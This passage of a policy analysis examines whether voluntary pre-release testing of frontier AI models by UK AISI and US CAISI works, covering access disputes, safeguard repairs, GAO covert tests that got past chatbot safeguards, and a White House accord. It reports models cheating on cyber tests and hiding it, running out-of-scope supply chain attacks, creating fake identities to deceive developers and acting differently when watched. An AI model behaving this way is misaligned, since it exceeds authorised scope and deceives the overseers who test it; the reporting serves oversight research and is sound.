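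Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that a regulator that punishes too readily breeds resentment and drives firms to look for loopholes, so they would agree with supporters of voluntary testing that punishment can make people less open. The two sides disagree about whether persuasion would work for long if nobody could punish.

Political scientists call a related idea the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with Fritz Scharpf. Companies negotiate differently when they know the state can impose a law if the talks fail. The body negotiating with them doesn't need powers of its own, as long as parliament could plausibly act. On this view, UK AISI gets its access partly because ministers might otherwise legislate.

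The British record only partly fits this explanation. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to give UK AISI a statutory basis to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. Three developers nevertheless signed their memoranda during 2025, the last in December. If they had signed mainly because they feared the promised law, one might have expected their interest to fade as the plans stalled. But they may have expected the plans to be revived.

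Ministers began talking about legislation again in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, but the threat was weak. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider regulation that would force developers to allow testing before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that has long wanted statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach, pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The same month, senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the chair's statement in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade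 Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The American agreements of May 2026 fit the theory better. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed while the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models. But a month earlier Anthropic had declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. This probably made regulation more likely, but it probably also made government testing seem more useful to other developers, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more in their decision to sign.

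Meta's case is more informative. The White House pressed the company in June, and in August officials met Meta and three other developers to persuade them to submit their models to security tests. Meta signed the September accord but is not known to have signed a testing agreement. At least with Meta, pressure without a definite penalty seems to have produced a promise more readily than access to its models.

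### What developers and testers say

The testers describe a technical partnership. Davies said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back, adding, "They actually strengthen their system with us." This supports the idea that developers want expertise, although Davies can see how companies behave more easily than why their executives agreed to take part.

Developers tend to describe the work in similar terms, as Microsoft did in its post about its CAISI agreement. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that signed to avoid regulation would have little reason to say so.

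Narayan credited Britain's long relationship with the United States when he announced in October that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the relationship was built on trust, but warned that a country which relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, but note that its access relies on the developers' goodwill. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible but did not guarantee access to new models.

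Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than most in asking for legal requirements. In November 2026 he proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This counts against the idea that Anthropic shares its models only because the testers have no legal powers. But a company may prefer a law that also binds its competitors, especially if it can help write it.

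Anthropic's choice of testers for Mythos suggests that a lack of regulatory powers is not enough to win a developer's trust. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing in April 2026. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but Anthropic did not give Mythos to any of them. Anthropic more likely chose UK AISI for its skill, its size and Britain's close ties with Washington.

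## When has access been refused, delayed or withdrawn?

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, which had received the original Mythos in April. Critics of voluntary testing see this as the system's obvious flaw, because a developer that shares one model can withhold the next, which may be the one that most needs testing. Two earlier disputes, in 2024 and 2025, had raised the same worry on weaker evidence.

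### The promise made at Bletchley

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister there, told MPs that nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on "pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. In this summary, Clifford did not specify which models the companies would share or how long before release. The committee later referred to a "reported agreement".

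The institute had begun testing models by February 2024. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let it test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained about the practicalities rather than refusing on principle, calling such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Two days before Politico's article appeared, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had received the developers' forthcoming models and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan would not discuss particular models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). She told MPs only that the government expected "relevant action" where testers found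 risks.

In May the committee said the reported lack of access would be a major concern if accurate. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say which developers had changed their models, which had declined to, and which had refused access. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the department did not reply when the magazine asked whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide.

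The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* treated the episode as a sign that voluntary agreements were "fraying", but it relied on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them. The government's reply to the committee in January 2025 is more useful evidence. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government told the committee it was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after release. So 14 months after the summit, officials were still negotiating at least some of the access that Clifford had described as agreed.

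Politico was therefore probably right that access was patchy in spring 2024. It is harder to show that any company broke its promise, because the public accounts of the promise contain so few terms.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had credited with sharing a model, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document describing its safety tests. Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and Google did not address the question in its statement. The company had given UK AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

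In late April, more than a month after the launch, Google published 17 pages on its evaluations. They mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google DeepMind then told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI after all.

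Google appears to have given the institute access only after the release, however. The institute could still look for and report faults, but the public was already using the model. Google doesn't seem to have explained the delay. The company did provide Gemini 3 before its release later that year, and in December it signed the memorandum promising priority access. The lawmakers' letter may have encouraged this, though the company could have planned it anyway.

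A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their newest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Three months earlier, he had said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since its founding (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Without a list of the models UK AISI tested and those it requested but did not get, nobody outside government can calculate how often developers refuse access. The known cases are the ones that journalists uncovered or companies admitted, so there may be others.

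### Mythos 5.1

British officials had some warning before September 2026. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the latest versions of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July the Commons science committee warned that British scientists could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new models would mean for Britain.

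Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It offered the model, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme it had formed after launching the original Mythos, and UK AISI was not among them (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Other customers could use Fable 5.1, which has the same base model but stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 too, but those safeguards would hide some of what the base model could do.

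Anthropic declined to explain the decision. It had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude UK AISI, but had no confirmation. Others in government feared that the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models altogether. These accounts come from Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, so the details deserve some caution.

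No public evidence seems to show that Anthropic kept its next model from UK AISI because it disliked the publicity from an earlier test. Anthropic had excluded every organisation outside the United States, so it doesn't appear to have singled out UK AISI. The possibility arises because UK AISI had reported in August that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cyber tests. Anthropic responded that the test had deliberately run without the model's usual restrictions and with internet access. Critics of voluntary access fear that companies will withhold new models from testers who publish unwelcome findings.

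MPs also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that the institute had taken until that week to respond to a meeting request made in July. It had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament has few other ways to find out whether developers are cooperating, since ministers won't discuss individual models.

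De Zoete acknowledged the loss in a letter to MPs that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, the institute's relationships let it test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

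This defence is reasonable if the aim is to warn ministers about what AI can now do. Two leading models released in the same month may well have similar abilities, so testing one gives a fair idea of what the other can do. But a test of Astra can't reveal a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, or show whether Mythos 5.1 would repeat its predecessor's behaviour on the open internet.

### The American request

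On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted time to secure American systems before its partners received the models.

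A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that the institute should play a leading part in AI safety worldwide.

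Earlier, in June, the same White House office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disputed that when they spoke to CNBC.

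Access seems to have improved within weeks. Narayan announced the tests of Gemini 4 Argon and other new models on 12 October. He said he was "very confident" of access to the latest generation because of the government's conversations with the United States, according to The Indian Express. ITPro reported that the institute was again receiving major American models before their release.

Narayan did not name the other models, and Argon comes from a company that Politico had not mentioned. His announcement therefore does not establish whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or how long it had access to Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

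### Who held the models back?

Google DeepMind appears to have chosen to delay access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government probably had more influence over access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic shut out all foreign organisations at once, said it was coordinating wider access with Washington, and had been subject to the export ban in June. The official who spoke to Politico also described the policy of American review as established.

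The problem with this explanation is that OpenAI gave Astra to UK AISI before releasing it in the same month. If Washington applied one rule to every frontier model, the institute should have received both models or neither. Perhaps American officials had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Or Anthropic might have excluded foreigners without being asked, because it had more reason than OpenAI to fear another ban. Nobody has published a request about Mythos 5.1 dated before its launch, so we can't tell whether either explanation is right.

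UK AISI lost access because another government intervened, not because developers stopped trusting it, and talks between the two governments seem to have solved much of the problem. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly point this out. But it also means that a tester can do everything right, keep developers' trust, and still lose access to a model for reasons it can't influence.

The reported American policy concerns the order of testing and does not forbid British tests outright, but going second can leave the British testers with too little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch, and UK AISI needs 15 days for its tests. If both governments start at once, UK AISI finishes 15 days before launch. If the Americans go first and take 20 days, UK AISI has 10 days left and must drop a third of its work. If they take all 30, it receives the model on launch day. These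 numbers are invented, but the American classified assessments can in fact take up to 30 days.

In the last case the developer could truthfully say it had shared the model with UK AISI, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the testers would have lost their best chance to get a fault fixed before anyone could exploit it.

### Could a British law have prevented the September loss?

Even with the statutory basis that ministers promised UK AISI in January 2025, testing would have stayed voluntary and Anthropic could still have declined.

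A law with an access power would require developers to hand over a model before offering it in Britain. It might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anyone there. But Fable 5.1 uses the same base model. If Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 to British customers, and the law let UK AISI demand a reduced-safeguard version of any model behind a product on the British market, the institute could have tested something very close to Mythos 5.1. If the law covered only the finished product, the institute would have received Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on.

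Such a law would also have changed Anthropic's and OpenAI's position when the White House asked them to wait. A company with a legal duty in Britain can tell American officials that it has no choice. They might accept this if they care only mildly about who tests first, but otherwise they can replace the request with an order, as they did in June. The company would then have to break one country's law, and an American company would almost certainly break Britain's, because its headquarters and many of its staff are within reach of American courts and it can leave the British market if it has to.

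Britain could respond by fining the company or keeping the model off the British market, but neither would give UK AISI the model. Threatening to keep Mythos 5.1 off the market would have had no effect, since Britain didn't have the model. The regulator that MPs proposed in November 2026 would face the same problem.

A law would be more useful against delay. If it guaranteed UK AISI 15 days with each model before launch in Britain, a slow American review would push back that launch instead of shortening the tests. Developers would have a commercial reason to press American officials to hurry, or to let both governments test at the same time. But British users might get new models later than everyone else, and a developer might decide that Britain's fairly small market wasn't worth the trouble.

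So a British access power probably would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, unless Parliament had written it to cover the shared base model and Washington had let Anthropic comply. It would have had a better chance of securing early access to Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, if the companies wanted to sell them in Britain and the White House did no more than ask. The United States wouldn't face this conflict if it gave CAISI an access power, because the leading developers and the tester would answer to the same government.

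### Testing without permission

CAISI needed no permission to evaluate openly published Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and GLM-5.2, and neither the companies nor the Chinese government can take back the copies CAISI already has.

These tests start after the release, so they can't prevent it. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can add a safeguard on its own servers the same day, but a developer that has published its weights can't change the copies people have downloaded. Early access would therefore be especially valuable for open models, but a tester without an agreement has to wait for publication.

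Testers can also pose as ordinary customers. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did this with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, four widely used American chatbots it had chosen using survey and web traffic data. Its investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They then tried to get information that would help someone carry out the attack, MeriTalk reported when the GAO published its findings on 18 November.

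At some point, the safeguards on all four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got round them every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to write plans, which the GAO judged largely viable after research, surveillance and consultations with experts. The GAO did not publish the prompts or methods, or say which chatbot produced which result.

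In a covert test, unlike one under a voluntary agreement, the company doesn't know which customers are testers, so it can't prepare a special version for them or narrow the test plan. The GAO also didn't need the companies' goodwill to publish an unflattering report, though it printed their replies.

The GAO agreed with Anthropic's reply that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers, and it asked where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO referred to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had eventually provided information someone could use in an attack.

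OpenAI's question matters because the investigators were not novices and had other sources. The tests show that the safeguards failed, but not how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have found elsewhere. Measuring that would require a comparison group doing the same task without a chatbot.

The results were also slow to appear. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched newer models than the ones the GAO tested in spring. A tester with early access can report a fault privately while the developer is still working on the model.

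Covert testers also lack the deeper access that a developer can grant, and they can test only what a company will sell them. A developer may restrict a model it considers especially dangerous to a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, so a covert tester can't simply sign up.

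## Do developers act on what the testers find?

Developers do repair flaws that CAISI and UK AISI report, and OpenAI once did so within a business day. But there seems to be no public case in which a finding by either institute delayed or limited a release. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the developers.

### Repairs in 2025

In the fastest known repair, OpenAI fixed a security problem in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. ChatGPT Agent uses websites and other software to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access to it and attacked the released version in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because of OpenAI's other protections.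 It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time.

OpenAI had good reasons to hurry, since customers were already using the product and CAISI had shown that the attack worked. The repair also didn't require OpenAI to postpone anything.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. OpenAI gave the testers models with reduced safeguards, unreleased versions of the safeguards, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. When they found a weakness, OpenAI changed the system and the testers attacked it again. The two teams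 met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to more training for its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. It does not say how many led to no change. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but its attempts to develop one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. UK AISI's judgment is better evidence than a list of fixes, because it comes from attacking the repaired system.

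Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic patched a flaw that let misleading labels hide harmful content from an early version. Another jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which was probably the most demanding repair in either company's account. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took.

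### Repairs in 2026

The six-hour jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that OpenAI produced a patch, but that a configuration problem stopped UK AISI from checking it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the patch worked.

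The next model was no harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI was more definite about the findings of four private testing firms, saying it had mitigated all of those findings before launch.

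OpenAI argues that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so a developer should make them slow and expensive to find and watch for accounts that misuse them. UK AISI's results support the first claim. By December 2025 it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If developers had to wait until nobody could break their safeguards, they might never release a model. But the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

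But the GPT-5.6 results also show that a promise to fix reported flaws can mean little. A developer can block each jailbreak the testers report and still leave a dozen similar ones working. Anthropic's restructuring in 2025 was an attempt to avoid this.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to be better at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. It credits new training techniques, and it also continued its internal and external testing. UK AISI's jailbreaks may have contributed, but the published figures do not separate their effect. However, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2, released in November, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted which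 requests the model would refuse.

Some problems that testers find have no obvious fix. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in one set of cyber tests. In a separate test with impossible targets, the model often described its strategy as cheating in its private reasoning but played this down or left it out when reporting to the user. OpenAI published these results in the system card but did not describe any changes made in response. A company can block a jailbreak by adding a filter, but it may have to retrain a model to make it more honest about its work.

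Developers can also respond by changing how the tests are run. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July. In response, OpenAI planned to create clearer ways to report and escalate such incidents, and to meet with national AI institutes and other testers about safer practices. These steps could make future tests safer even if the models' behaviour doesn't improve.

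### What happened to CAISI's findings?

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* claimed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The GPT-5.6 card fits the claim about UK AISI, which it names in its account of jailbreak testing. That account also mentions the private firms, but no CAISI finding. The claim about the Mythos and Fable card rests on Transformer's reading of it.

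Even if Transformer is right about both cards, CAISI may still have tested the models. Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing frontier models. The system card for GPT-5.5, published a few months earlier, has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and UK AISI. A test of what a model can do may find no vulnerability for the developer to fix, and a developer could not publish classified results.

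But the difference affects what outsiders can learn. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the work on Anthropic's classifiers, both from 2025, are still the best public evidence that CAISI's testing leads to repairs. Nothing comparable seems to have appeared since CAISI signed its three new agreements in May 2026.

### Has a finding ever held back a release?

Developers have held back models, as Anthropic did with the original Mythos, but they said they did so because of their own assessments. The White House intervened over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions.

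GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because UK AISI found alarming behavior in it before release. The institute gave Astra a simulated security-testing task to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. Astra completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

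UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models had never done. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

UK AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block this kind of activity, so it did not test the model as customers would have used it. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI concluded only that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

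OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and UK AISI's results became public later that month. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether by users or by the model itself. It also isolated its internal systems more strictly and monitored everything the model did on them. These measures suit the problem that UK AISI found. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, so the company had reason to take them anyway. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI appears to have said when OpenAI received the results or which measures it had already planned.

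The closest thing to a delay came with the next version. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting accurately on its own work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* attributes the decision to internal tests. UK AISI had found the same kind of problem in GPT-6 Astra, and its work might have led OpenAI to look harder for it in the successor, but nobody has documented that influence.

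UK AISI also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and did not expect any model released in 2026 to defeat. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

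UK AISI had again tested the models without their usual safeguards. The network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. So the test does not show that the public product could break into a well-defended company.

UK AISI published the result on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter cyber safeguards and that customers must pass extra security checks for wider access. So OpenAI limited what most customers could do with the model, but it did not say that UK AISI's result was the reason.

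The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's adviser on computer security, did respond publicly to the result. It told organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Defenders can act on a finding whatever the developer decides, but they would have had more time if they had received this one before the launch.

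A good testing arrangement might rarely delay a release. OpenAI and UK AISI worked together for months in 2025, so OpenAI could repair flaws as the testers found them and still launch on schedule. OpenAI says that such continuing work can yield more than a single evaluation before each launch. Delays are therefore not the only measure of success, but this argument is less convincing for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released while UK AISI was still finding ways through its safeguards. No known agreement sets a level of risk at which a developer must wait, so a developer can take a finding seriously and still release the model without breaking a promise.

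### Studies of voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden White House, including outside testing, sharing information with governments and protecting model weights. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had taken the relevant action. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

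The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it signed about a year after the first group. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but its individual scores average 17%. The companies did best, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically.

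These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too much openness about security can be dangerous. They also could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the body that became CAISI. So the study counts an agreement to share models as success. None of its 30 questions covers whether a company fixed the problems outside testers found or delayed a model because of them, so a company could score 100% while ignoring every finding.

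The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, have a similar limitation. They center on a safety framework, in which each company sets out how it will manage severe risks. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its framework, but to check whether the company followed it when a launch was at stake, they would need to know what its testers found and how its managers responded.

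### Who checks the White House accord?

Meta and five other companies signed the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. It adds no regulatory requirements, though President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to try to ensure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. The internal team and the board committee must both ensure that any problems are "remediated", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord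 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The accord therefore leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they work with. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and does not specify a single testing method. None of its four layers gives CAISI a role. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It also noted that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using those evaluators.

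Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of its model's attempts to break into other systems. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which tells the staff to fix it before the next launch. If the staff fix only half the problem and the committee lets the launch go ahead, the accord gives no outsider a clear way to find out. The auditor could object, but the company could choose a different auditor next year.

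Still, the accord is more specific than its predecessor. O'Brien and Miller reported in 2023 that some of the promises the first seven companies made to Biden called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The 2026 accord assigns those jobs, and its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. But it does not appear to require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and let the public verify it.

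### Whose account is it?

Companies choose which repairs to publicise, so developers as a group may look more responsive than they are. Suppose UK AISI reports 20 flaws to each of two developers. One repairs 18 and the other six, and each publishes a post describing its five most impressive repairs. The two would look equally responsive to outsiders, and a third developer that had refused to share its model would not appear in these accounts.

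The institutes have done little to correct this. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their repairs in September 2025, NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI did the same. Both institutes had taken part in the work, so their endorsement is some evidence that the companies' accounts are accurate, but neither published a list of the flaws it had reported and what the companies did about each one.

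Secrecy can also hide cases where developers did act on test findings. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards leaves out details that might help attackers, so the company may have made fixes that outsiders don't know about. A company that hadn't announced a launch date might also delay the launch by two weeks after a worrying test and never mention it. So the lack of a documented delay is only moderate evidence that delays do not happen.

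OpenAI has published some unflattering results, including UK AISI's success in every round against GPT-5.6. UK AISI's reports on Astra were also plainly unwelcome publicity for the company. These examples make it less likely that the public record contains only good news. But they describe what the testers found, and the record has much less on what the developer did next.

Without helping attackers, the institutes could publish how many serious flaws they reported in a year, how many the developers said they had repaired, and how many of those repairs the institutes had tested for themselves. British MPs asked for something close to this in 2024, and the government has still not published it.

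## Does having no powers keep the body neutral?

CAISI publishes little of what it learns about American models, so outsiders have to trust that it tests fairly and reports what it finds. Supporters of the present system say a body without regulatory powers can earn this trust by being neutral. Neutrality can mean treating rival developers alike, or it can mean independence from politicians in what the body finds and publishes. In 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's director, told the centre to stop publishing, and made the biggest decisions about model releases largely without it. There is much less evidence that CAISI favoured any American company.

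### Two directors in four months

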